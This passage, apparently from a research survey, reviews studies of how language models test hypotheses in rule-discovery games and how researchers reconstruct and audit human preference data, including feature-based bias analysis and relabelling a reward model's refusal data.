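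Qiu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to patch its rules instead of replacing them. In one case it started with "Remove the value 2 from the input list", and when that failed, it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained it and 2 otherwise. Patching works when the first guess is nearly right, but it rarely fixes one that is completely wrong. Corrupting one example in eight also reduced the model's accuracy substantially. People did worse with corrupted examples too, but their relative drop was smaller. This is a concern for preference data, where one careless choice in eight would not be unusual.

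### Twelve models and a misleading start

In FALSIFYBENCH, the player is a language model that chooses its own tests. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the player starts with three items from a narrower category inside it. One game begins with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate), which are all vertebrates. At each turn, the player either states its current guess and proposes three more items, or announces an answer. A second copy of the same model, called the oracle, judges whether the items fit the rule. The player has 20 turns, and a wrong answer doesn't end the game.

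The start of each game puts the player in Wason's position. If the player guesses "vertebrate", a salmon, a frog and an eagle will get a yes, as will any other three vertebrates. A butterfly, a crab and a snail will also get a yes, which refutes the guess. A hammer, a shoe and a brick are a less useful negative test because they get a no, as "vertebrate" predicts, although this does rule out broader guesses such as "physical object".

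Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 12 models on 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of its games, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 68%. Both are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%, and the other non-reasoning models solved 33% to 35%. Small reasoning models did worst: Qwen3.5-9B solved 21% and GPT-5-Nano solved 12%.

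Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and between 66% and 82% of those run by the models without reasoning training. Models that relied more on positive tests solved fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The link also held in a regression across all 1,200 games that accounted for differences between models, where a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of positive tests was associated with about a third lower odds of success.

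Bad feedback from the oracle was another possible explanation, so a person checked a sample of its judgements. Most models were right 85% to 95% of the time as oracles, and their errors made no clear difference to the results. MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano performed similarly as oracles but solved 35%, 58% and 12% of the games, respectively.

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that negative testing is the main reason models succeed. They designed the games to reward it, so the result doesn't show that negative tests are better in general. The evidence is also correlational, so it can't establish that changing the tests would change the outcome. But almost all the models had too narrow a guess on more than half of the turns, so they usually needed negative tests.

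Failed games also contained more guesses that overlapped only partly with the rule. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a guess was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in successful ones. Some of these guesses were about spelling instead of meaning, for example that all the items start with the letter "a". At least one guess of this kind appeared in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games. Failed games last longer, which gives such a guess more chances to appear, so it may be a sign that the model has run out of better guesses as much as a cause of failure. A similar mistake in a preference loop would be to explain someone's choices by the first word of each answer.

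### Prompts that make models test differently

Jhaveri and colleagues changed how models test their guesses, then measured the effect. Their game uses triples of numbers, like Wason's, but each starting triple fits at least four plausible rules. For instance, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3", only one of which is the hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the player states a guess and proposes a test. An episode counts as solved if any guess is correct.

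The results cover eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with step-by-step thinking and once without. With the standard instructions, success over 80 episodes ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven proposed more tests that fitted their guess than tests that contradicted it. They proposed between 0.14 and 0.72 contradicting tests for each fitting one, compared with 1.79 for Wason's best participants. Across models and prompts, a higher ratio of contradicting to fitting tests was associated with more success.

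The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the player to pick one property of the last triple and propose a new triple that is opposite in that respect. After 2, 4, 6, it might try odd numbers or a decreasing sequence. *Dual-Goal* asks the player to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. A triple that breaks the original rule then becomes an example of something the player wants to learn about. These are the average success rates:

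| Instructions | Six models with thinking | Five models without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, which is the figure for models with thinking. For models without thinking, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal hurt performance, perhaps because stating two rules at once was too hard without reasoning first.

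This is better evidence than a correlation would be that how a model tests its guesses affects what it discovers. But the instructions might also have helped in other ways, such as by drawing attention to more properties of the triples. The evidence about speed is weaker. Think-in-Opposites reduced the number of turns to a correct guess for five of the six thinking models, but turns were counted only in solved episodes, and the solved episodes being compared may differ in difficulty.

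Training can make a model keep the new behaviour without the special prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests that it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, and its success rate with the standard instructions rose from 41% to 64%. They then gave it the Blicket test, a game from developmental psychology in which the player places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on and how they combine. Its success rate there rose from 57% to 77%, although the training had involved only numbers. Using the Think-in-Opposites prompt during the Blicket test worked better, with 86% success. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved a lot on the number game but little on the Blicket test.

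A preference loop could also instruct the model to think in opposites. After a pair in which the short answer was also the accurate one, the model would write another pair on the same subject with one property reversed, so that the short answer contains the error. None of these experiments tested this with human choices.

### Letting a calculation choose the test

Another remedy takes the final choice of test away from the language model. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* keeps several weighted rules and picks the experiment expected to give the most information. Its main test is based on Zendo, a game in which players build scenes from coloured blocks to discover which scenes obey a hidden rule. The player sees one scene that fits, tries seven more, and then classifies eight new scenes. Half of the new scenes obey the rule, so random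 guessing would get four right on average.

The researchers kept the method of tracking rules the same and changed only how the system chose its experiments:

| How the system chose each experiment | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The language model chose | 4.72 |
| A program built a random scene | 5.84 |
| The program picked the most informative of the language model's suggestions | 6.55 |

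The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, chose worse experiments than random selection did. The improvement in the last row comes from calculating which scene is most informative, not from the quality of the model's suggestions, because choosing the most informative of ten random scenes also scored 6.55. People averaged 5.26 on the same rules. A propose-and-refine method similar to that of Qiu and colleagues scored 6.18, so keeping weighted rules from one experiment to the next helped, but less than the choice of experiments did.

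Zendo's rules are strict, and the highest scores came from treating every candidate rule as strict, so that one contrary result eliminated it. A version that allowed for exceptions scored 5.35 but matched people's accuracy on different rules and scenes much better. It explained 57% of the variation, compared with 10% for the strict version. The researchers suggest that people expect rules to have exceptions because most regularities in the world do.

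### When to commit to a rule

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published a benchmark that examines how models decide when to stop testing and state an answer. It is based on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. The model plays one card per turn and learns whether it fits the hidden rule. The 26 rules range from "only red cards" to patterns that depend on the previous card. After each card, the model writes down its current hypothesis and how confident it is, then chooses whether to make an official guess. A round lasts up to 30 turns, and the model loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong guess.

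If the current rule is correct with probability p, guessing now instead of waiting a turn saves one point with probability p and loses two points with probability 1 − p. Guessing now therefore gives a higher expected score when p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above 0.67.

The benchmark covered 14 models, one of them at two reasoning settings, with 78 rounds each. Most were heavily overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. A guess seems justified at 80% confidence, but with a true chance of 20% it loses 1.4 points on average. Many models partly compensated by waiting until they were 80% or 90% confident before guessing. The comparison of confidence with accuracy counts every turn, so a model that repeats one wrong rule for 20 turns adds 20 errors, while an easy round that ends quickly adds few cases. This probably makes the models look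 somewhat worse than counting by round would.

GPT-5.2 Pro had the opposite problem. It waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule, which put it fifth in the overall ranking, with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. Yet its confidence was close to its accuracy, and it eventually solved 97% of rounds, more than any other model.

A preference loop faces the same trade-off with different penalties. If the penalty is c for acting on a wrong description and d for asking one more question, the loop should stop asking when the probability that its description is right reaches c / (c + d). If c is nine times d, that threshold is 90%. The formula is only useful if the probability is accurate, so the loop shouldn't rely on the model's stated confidence but can use the record of predictions on new comparisons. An accurate probability matters more here than in Eleusis, where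 a failed guess at least reveals that the rule was wrong.

Models also often wrote overly complicated rules. When the rule was that ranks must come in pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 included this condition but added others about suits and positions that happened to fit the cards so far. Models found familiar concepts more easily. "Only face cards" was easier than "only ace, 2 and 3", although the two rules are equally complex as computer code. The earlier argument about description languages predicts this effect.

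The benchmark also accepts any rule that makes the same decisions for the rest of the game. If the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" counts as correct. That rule would fail immediately in a new game that started with a black card. This is a reasonable way to score the game, but it measures predictive recovery, not semantic recovery.

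### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning models do better on both FALSIFYBENCH and the number game, but Jin, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). They gave models transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack. Each game mixed ordinary rules with invented ones. In poker, for example, five consecutive primes might beat three of a kind. The models had to state the rules from the transcript alone.

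Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On the invented ones, reasoning models did consistently worse than models that answered directly. For one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25% of the time. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule was correct and may have favoured its own phrasing, but this can't easily explain DeepSeek-V3's advantage.

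Jin and colleagues explain the result by errors that carry over from one step of reasoning to the next. Let e be the distance between the model's current belief and the truth. After step k it is

e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_{k−1} − γ_k ε_k

Here α measures how well the model's question at that step addresses the remaining error, from −1 to 1, γ is how far the step moves the belief, and ε is random error in answering the question. If γ is 0.5 and α is 0.8, each step shrinks the error to 60% of its size. If α is −0.2, because the model's question is based on an irrelevant idea, each step enlarges the error by 10%, and five steps enlarge it by 61%.

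They also argue that there is a best number of steps, after which further reasoning makes the answer worse. The formula's simplest case has no such turning point. If every step has the same γ and the same independent spread of α and ε, the expected squared error moves in only one direction as steps are added. A turning point requires something to change between steps, such as later steps becoming less relevant. That is plausible for a model that has already produced its best ideas, but it is an additional assumption.

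Jin and colleagues found more direct evidence in the failed transcripts. In most of the games and models they examined, over 80% of failures came from solving a step badly, rather than from posing the wrong question or stopping at the wrong time. The most common error, at 40% to 61% of failures, was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits. The researchers then gave the models a fixed sequence of steps, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Together, these changes raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models overtook those that answered directly.

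The conflict with the other studies comes partly from the choice of models. Three of the four reasoning models in this study were 32-billion-parameter or "mini" versions, and the researchers compared them with larger models. Small reasoning models also did badly in FALSIFYBENCH. But size doesn't explain why o3 lost to GPT-4o, since o3 is not a small model.

The task also matters, because Jin and colleagues' models read a fixed transcript, whereas the players in the other two studies could test a bad idea and be corrected. Two other studies with fixed examples also found weak results for reasoning models. In *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025), models infer rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "change b to a when it follows ba". The examples are enough to identify the rule, and a known algorithm can find it efficiently, but OpenAI's o3-mini still struggled. *The Curse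 of CoT* (2025) reports that, on tasks of learning from examples, reasoning models used 40 times as many tokens and at best matched ordinary models that answered directly.

The cleanest comparison is between the same model with and without thinking, and the results are mixed. In Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, thinking improved all three Qwen3 models, raising the largest from 33% to 41%. That model improved without testing its guesses better, since its ratio of tests that contradicted its guess to tests that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. On the Blicket test, thinking raised Qwen3-8B from 11% to 32% and Qwen3-14B from 25% to 50%, but lowered Qwen3-32B from 64% to 57%. Thinking therefore doesn't always help, even when a model can choose its own tests.

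The studies with fixed transcripts are the closer match for a loop that reads recorded comparisons, although their rules are far more artificial than most preferences. A reasoning proposer might make an error like the one with card suits by focusing on features that are easy to count, such as words or bullet points, when the person was responding to tone. Researchers can check this by planting a criterion about tone and running the same proposer with reasoning on and off.

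## Reconstructing choices already on record

Most data about human preferences are archived records of choices people made between two answers months or years ago, and researchers can no longer ask them about those choices. To explain the choices, researchers usually have a language model write a description from one part of the archive and test it on the rest. There is no planted rule to compare the description with, so most of the evidence comes from reconstruction accuracy. The meaning of an accuracy score depends heavily on what the executor would have chosen without a description.

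### Ordinary and reversed labels on AlpacaEval

Four people judged each of AlpacaEval's 648 pairs. Findeis and colleagues took the majority vote as the recorded choice and broke ties at random. In each of six runs, they drew 65 pairs for GPT-4o to write a constitution from and another 65 to test it on.

On the original labels, GPT-4o did very slightly worse with a constitution than as a default judge. Findeis and colleagues had expected no gain, because developers had probably already trained these models on very similar preferences.

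A match of this kind is little evidence of how much the description contributed, because the executor may already share the preference. If the constitution had read "select the better answer", the executor would have made much the same choices and scored the same. Even irrelevant rules can leave a fair score, as Henneking and Beger's control constitution did. The test is also too small to detect a modest difference. Each of the 65 pairs is worth 1.5 percentage points, and chance typically moves a score near 70% by almost six points.

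The reversed version of AlpacaEval is a better test. The default judge agreed with 27% of its recorded choices, and GPT-4o with a constitution agreed with 66%. When Findeis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 324 pairs in each half, the figures were 34% and 61%. In the smaller version, GPT-3.5-Turbo used the same GPT-4o constitutions and did no better than chance, so the model applying a description can fail even when the description contains useful information.

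The gain is large, but reversing the default judge's choices would have done better. The judge agrees with 27% of the reversed labels, so always picking the answer it considered worse would score about 73%, or about 66% in the larger version. The constitutions scored below both figures. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could work out from 65 examples that the choices went against its default preferences, and could put this into sentences that changed later choices. It doesn't show that the sentences captured anything more specific than that reversal. Using five times as many training pairs didn't raise the accuracy, although the default judge's shift from 27% to 34% suggests that the test pairs also differed between the two versions.

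Most people fall between these extremes, as Findeis and colleagues point out. They share much of the model's taste but differ on a few points. For such a person, the informative pairs are those where the default judge got the recorded choice wrong. Suppose it gets 73 of 100 pairs right. A description that corrects 10 of the 27 errors and introduces 4 new ones raises the total only to 79, but the corrected pairs show where the description helps.

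### Searching three archives for biases

A description can be useful even if it doesn't improve prediction, because it may reveal a preference that the dataset's makers didn't intend. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 400 principles and test them on 1,000 pairs of answers, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. They then selected by hand the principles that suggested a bias and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval.

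The principle favouring overly long answers matched the recorded choice in 57.1% of the Chatbot Arena pairs to which it applied and 57.7% of those in PRISM. With thousands of pairs in each dataset, this is very unlikely to be luck. Findeis and colleagues call it a strong preference, which seems overstated when the principle is wrong on more than 40% of those pairs. The principle's wording may also mislead, because the annotator applied it to most pairs and so was probably marking whichever answer was longer. People may simply like longer answers up to a point.

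The result was clearer for numbered lists. The principle favouring them was right on 72% of the relevant pairs in PRISM and 73% in AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval figure is more convincing because none of the 400 candidates came from that dataset. Other biases differed between datasets. PRISM participants often favoured neutral answers, while Chatbot Arena voters tended to reject answers that put neutrality before information.

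### Measurable and expressed preferences

ICAI can test only the principles its proposer generates. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead start by finding how the answers in a dataset differ, then have a language model name the differences, and only then look at which answers people chose.

Each record in their account has a prompt p, two answers r_A and r_B, and a label y for the winner. The probability of a record is the product of three factors:

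Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

The second factor depends on how the dataset's makers produced the answers, and the third on the people who judged them. A *measurable preference* is a feature that varies between the two answers of a pair, since the labels can't show a preference about a feature that never varies. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts the label.

Two datasets show how much the second factor matters. PRISM and Community Alignment, a newer collection, gave participants the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers that reflected diverse values, and these differ in content, for instance in whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps. A researcher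 can check how the answers differ before paying anyone to judge them.

### From embeddings to a regression

The first step subtracts the embedding of one answer from that of the other, which gives a list of numbers that records how the answers differ but that people can't interpret. Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild this difference from a small set of features. It has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four of them, on average, to describe a pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. Larger autoencoders gave more redundant features and hardly improved prediction.

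At this point each feature is only a number, so the second step gives it a name. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a phrase such as "uses emojis". To test whether the phrase describes the feature, GPT-5-mini applies it to 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active, marking which answer fits the phrase better or that neither fits. Movva and colleagues drop the feature if these marks don't correlate with its values. Because they test many features at once, they require stronger evidence of a correlation than usual.

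The labels enter only in the third step, a logistic regression:

Pr(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the value of one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, β and γ from the recorded choices. Both z and ℓ are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If β is 0.4, increasing the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to 60%.

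The length term ℓ controls for a common confound. Answers with headings tend to be long, so if people favoured long answers, headings would appear to help even if nobody cared about them. With ℓ in the formula, β measures how headings relate to people's choices among pairs with a similar difference in length. But the regression tests one feature at a time and controls only for length. If answers with headings also tend to give practical steps, both features will appear to matter even if people care about only one.

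Two other design choices limit what the method can find. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because correctness may dominate the choice between answers and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They also embedded only the answers, not the prompts. Adding the prompt didn't improve prediction, perhaps because the question is usually clear from the answer. But a feature built from answers alone can't directly express a condition such as "when the question is simple".

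### Three checks on the features

Movva and colleagues first tested whether the features predict choices, using AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher chance of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 across the datasets, and a reward model trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.766. The features therefore captured about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. They kept 84% of the unreadable embeddings' advantage, so most of the gap between the features and the reward model came from the embeddings.

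The second check used reasons that some Community Alignment participants had written for their choices. The method had no access to these reasons. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether any of the roughly four active features matched the participant's stated reason. At least one matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

This is better evidence than prediction alone, but comparing active with inactive features is a weak test. People explaining a choice naturally mention how the two answers differ, and only active features describe such differences. A stricter control would compare active features that predict people's choices with active features that don't. Stated reasons are also an imperfect standard, since they are often brief and people are poor at reporting why they chose.

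Three outside machine-learning researchers read the 47 features that significantly predicted choices in five of the datasets. They rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with ICAI and found over one and a half times as many significant preferences as ICAI did.

### What people expressed

The table gives some of the results. The last column is the change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature, with length held constant.

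| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
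| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Preferences often conflicted between datasets. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini apply the same descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each dataset and found that flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets to train one model. A single description of the mixture would average the preferences of the two audiences and might not fit either.

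The sustainability correlation would mislead anyone who read it as a value. The participants were probably rejecting digressions rather than environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant to the question, and 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could nevertheless learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

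Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's choices, but still consider them important because a model in training can pick up any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it influenced the person. A list of correlates is therefore a reasonable warning about what a model may learn, even when it is a poor description of what people value.

### Changing the labels

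LMArena's voters disliked refusals even when the request was toxic and the other answer was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs, choosing those in which the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model on the corrected data and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. The model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects such as mathematics.

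Unlike the regression, the relabelling is an experiment, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect. It shows that those labels were making the reward model unsafe, but it adds no evidence about why the voters chose as they did. In the corrected labels, the researchers' judgement overrides the voters' choices. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's chatbot ratings after the correction, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

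### Weights for each person

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much people differ. They gave each person their own weight for a feature and assumed that these weights follow a normal distribution around the dataset's average. The spread of that distribution measures how subjective the feature is. A preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists was by far the most subjective feature, with a spread of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next. Most participants preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, so a description of the group as preferring lists would be wrong about them.

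To personalise predictions, the researchers started each frequent participant at the group's average weight and adjusted it using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations. Changing only the weight for paragraphs raised AUC on the person's other conversations by up to 1.1 percentage points, a small gain but from a feature anyone can understand. Early on, conversations whose two answers differed most in format were more informative than random ones. A developer can use the same approach to personalise formatting without personalising political content, which is hard to do with an ordinary reward model.

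### Reasons from a debate

Another way to widen the search is to collect more reasons for each choice. ICAI's proposer explains a choice in a single pass. Clifford and colleagues instruct theirs to write principles about distinct qualities, but these still come from one reading of the pair. In *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026), a language model debates the choice in several assumed roles. If someone preferred one story to another, the model might credit the ending in one role and the dialogue in another. The method turns the competing reasons into principles, which either a language model or a decision tree uses to choose. A decision tree is a fixed series of simple questions, so a reader can trace how it resolved a conflict between principles.

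Kingslin and colleagues tested the method on two collections of judgements about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. The tasks include thinking of new uses for an object, designing experiments and writing long stories. Averaged across tasks, the method predicted choices better than both deliberative prompting, in which a model weighs the options before choosing, and other methods based on principles. Language models that compared the constitutions also chose those from the debate more often.

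Creative work is a sensible place to try debate, because a person can prefer a story for many reasons. But the roles in a debate have no more access to the person's thinking than a single proposer has. They produce more candidate reasons, and only a test against the recorded choices can separate the good ones from the merely plausible. To show that the debate itself helps, an experiment would have to give ICAI's proposer the same number of attempts. Approval from language models adds little evidence, since they may favour a constitution for being detailed or well written.

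*Beyond Preferences* (2026) starts from human reasons and values instead of simulated ones. In its survey, participants overwhelmingly preferred the resulting constitution to one from ICAI, though models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on benchmarks. People may prefer a constitution because it expresses values they would like to hold, which may differ from those their past choices reflect.

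### Rival descriptions with the same score

Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Two constitutions that each reproduce 66% of the choices are each wrong on 34% of the pairs, so if they are never wrong on the same pair, they disagree with each other on 68% of them. They could also make exactly the same choices and differ only in wording.

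A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing the two sets of choices. The pairs on which the sets differ are worth examining or showing to new participants. Publishing one constitution without this comparison makes it seem better supported than it is. The risk is greatest when the constitution describes a group of people. Findeis and colleagues note that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice, and their software displays a warning about this every time it produces a constitution.

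### The ceiling set by disagreement

No description can reproduce every choice if people disagree about the same pair. If a proportion p of people would pick answer A, a description does best by naming the more popular answer, which matches a recorded choice with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If p is 0.73 for every pair, the highest possible expected score is 73%, so a description that scores 66% is only 7 points below the best achievable result.

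Recording a majority vote raises the maximum accuracy a description can reach. With four independent judges, the chance that at least three pick A is 0.704 and the chance of a tie is 0.233. If a coin toss settles ties, as in AlpacaEval, the recorded choice is A with probability 0.704 + 0.233/2, or 82%. The recorded choices for tied pairs are then random, so getting half of them wrong doesn't indicate a flaw in the description.

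Researchers can estimate this ceiling only if several people judged the same pairs, and many archives have only one judgement per pair. Movva and colleagues used their reward model's AUC of 0.766 as a practical stand-in for the best achievable score. If the reward model misses something that people respond to, that figure is too low, and the features capture less than two-thirds of the available signal.

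The ceiling also assumes one description for everyone. If 60% of people always want the concise answer and 40% always want the detailed one, a single description can't reproduce more than 60% of the choices. Two descriptions could reproduce all of them if the archive records who made each choice. Without names, researchers can still use a statistical model to look for signs that the choices come from more than one ordering.

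### Several orderings in one record

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this idea to language models' own choices. Seven open models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from the online Moral Machine experiment. The researchers repeated each comparison with different wordings and with the options in both orders.

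The models were often inconsistent in ways that random slips around one ordering can't explain. Suppose a chooser has one utility for each option and the noise works the same way for all of them. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. GPT-OSS-20B clearly broke this rule. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations remained significant for every model and task even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

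A mixture of consistent orderings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model ranks three options ABC in a third of trials, BCA in another third, and CAB in the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of trials. Fitted to these choices, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for each pair.

Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a model with up to five orderings, or components:

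P(i over j) = Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(u_ik − u_jk)))]

The chooser uses component k with probability π_k. With probability α_k, it then chooses by coin toss; otherwise, it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that component's utilities u. The coin toss allows for language models that choose at random instead of deciding.

A mixture with more components will nearly always fit its own data better, so Chawla and colleagues held out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. Its gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. They attribute the weak results to the language models having nearly a single ordering in those two tasks, but their own estimates don't fit this explanation well. They found more than one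 component for five of the seven language models on jokes and four on populations, so the number of components found is evidently a poor guide to whether they help prediction.

Extra orderings needn't represent different values either. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two components and 41st in its main one. This is confusion about a fact, so a proposer that described it as a preference would be inventing one. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors affecting several comparisons together could look like separate orderings, and that they have no independent check on the components. In reconstruction, a default judge or executor is itself a language model. If its choices come from several orderings, its score alone doesn't show which one it used.

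They also fitted the mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, tended to spare children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, tended to spare doctors, executives and other people of high status, and a third had 15%. The predictive tests covered only the language models, so the only support for the human components is how well they fit the recorded choices. The weights are also shares of comparisons, not of people, so the 26% could reflect a quarter of the participants favouring high status throughout, or most of them doing so in a quarter of their choices.

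## Whether a description works with other models, people and items

A held-out score applies only to the list of principles, executor, group of people and source of answers used in the test. Anyone who uses the list will probably change at least one of these, for example by running it on a cheaper model, trying it on another person or training a chatbot to satisfy it. Each change needs its own test, and a drop in accuracy doesn't always count against the description. A description of one person's taste should fit a stranger less well, but its meaning shouldn't depend on which model reads it.

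### The same principles with a different executor

Suppose a list has two principles, "select the more accurate answer" and "select the more concise answer". A user asks how to reset a router. Answer A takes 300 words and gets every step right, while answer B takes 80 words and gets one step wrong. The first principle favours A and the second favours B, and the list has no rule for which principle takes priority.

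When the concision principle favors B and the accuracy principle favors A, a majority vote ties and needs a tie-breaking rule. Clifford and colleagues pick whichever answer came first. A *priority vote* follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training comparisons. If the concision principle was right 64% of the time and the accuracy principle 61%, the priority vote picks B. A prompted language model will probably pick A, because it already treats a wrong instruction as worse than a long one. If a third principle, "select the answer with numbered steps", is added and only B has numbered steps, the majority vote picks B, even though people's views about errors have not changed.

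Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They used six language models on each dataset, and for each of the 18 combinations they selected 30 principles and changed only the executor. Two of the executors learned from the training votes how to combine the principles. One was a single decision tree and the other was LightGBM, which sums the outputs of many small trees. The table gives average accuracy with principles from the original ICAI and from ICAI+, which rewrites weak principles.

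| Executor | ICAI, training | ICAI, test | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 66.4% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

With ICAI principles, the prompted model and the majority vote made the same choice on 73.4% of test comparisons. Exactly one of them was right on each of the other 26.6%. Since the prompted model was 3.8 points more accurate overall, it must have avoided the majority vote's error on 15.2% of all comparisons and made an error of its own on 11.4%. With ICAI+ principles, agreement rose to 78.4% and the difference in accuracy shrank to 0.9 points, within the margin of error.

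Clifford and colleagues conclude that a score reflects both the constitution and its executor. Their comparison has no default judge, meaning a model given no principles, so it can't show how much of the prompted model's accuracy comes from its own preferences. A rough check suggests those preferences could account for much of it. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o scored 64.1% with ICAI principles and 68.0% with ICAI+ principles, while the default judge of Findeis and colleagues, also GPT-4o, scored 72.6%. The prompts and test pairs differed, so the gap isn't reliable.

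Majority vote shows the principles more clearly because it adds nothing to the annotator's votes. Its accuracy falls from 69.5% in training to 60.7% on test, apparently in part because the greedy selection fits the list too closely to the training comparisons. When Clifford and colleagues instead ranked principles by their individual scores, training accuracy was 3.7 points lower but test accuracy was slightly higher.

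Narrow principles probably also contribute to the drop in accuracy from training to test. In one run on AlpacaEval, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote the principles and the procedure selected 30. At least half of these applied to no more than about two of the 520 training comparisons, so they could easily be right by luck. The 30 principles averaged 88% accuracy in training and 59% on test. ICAI+ discards many such narrow principles early, and the majority vote lost 5.6 points between training and test with its lists, instead of 8.8.

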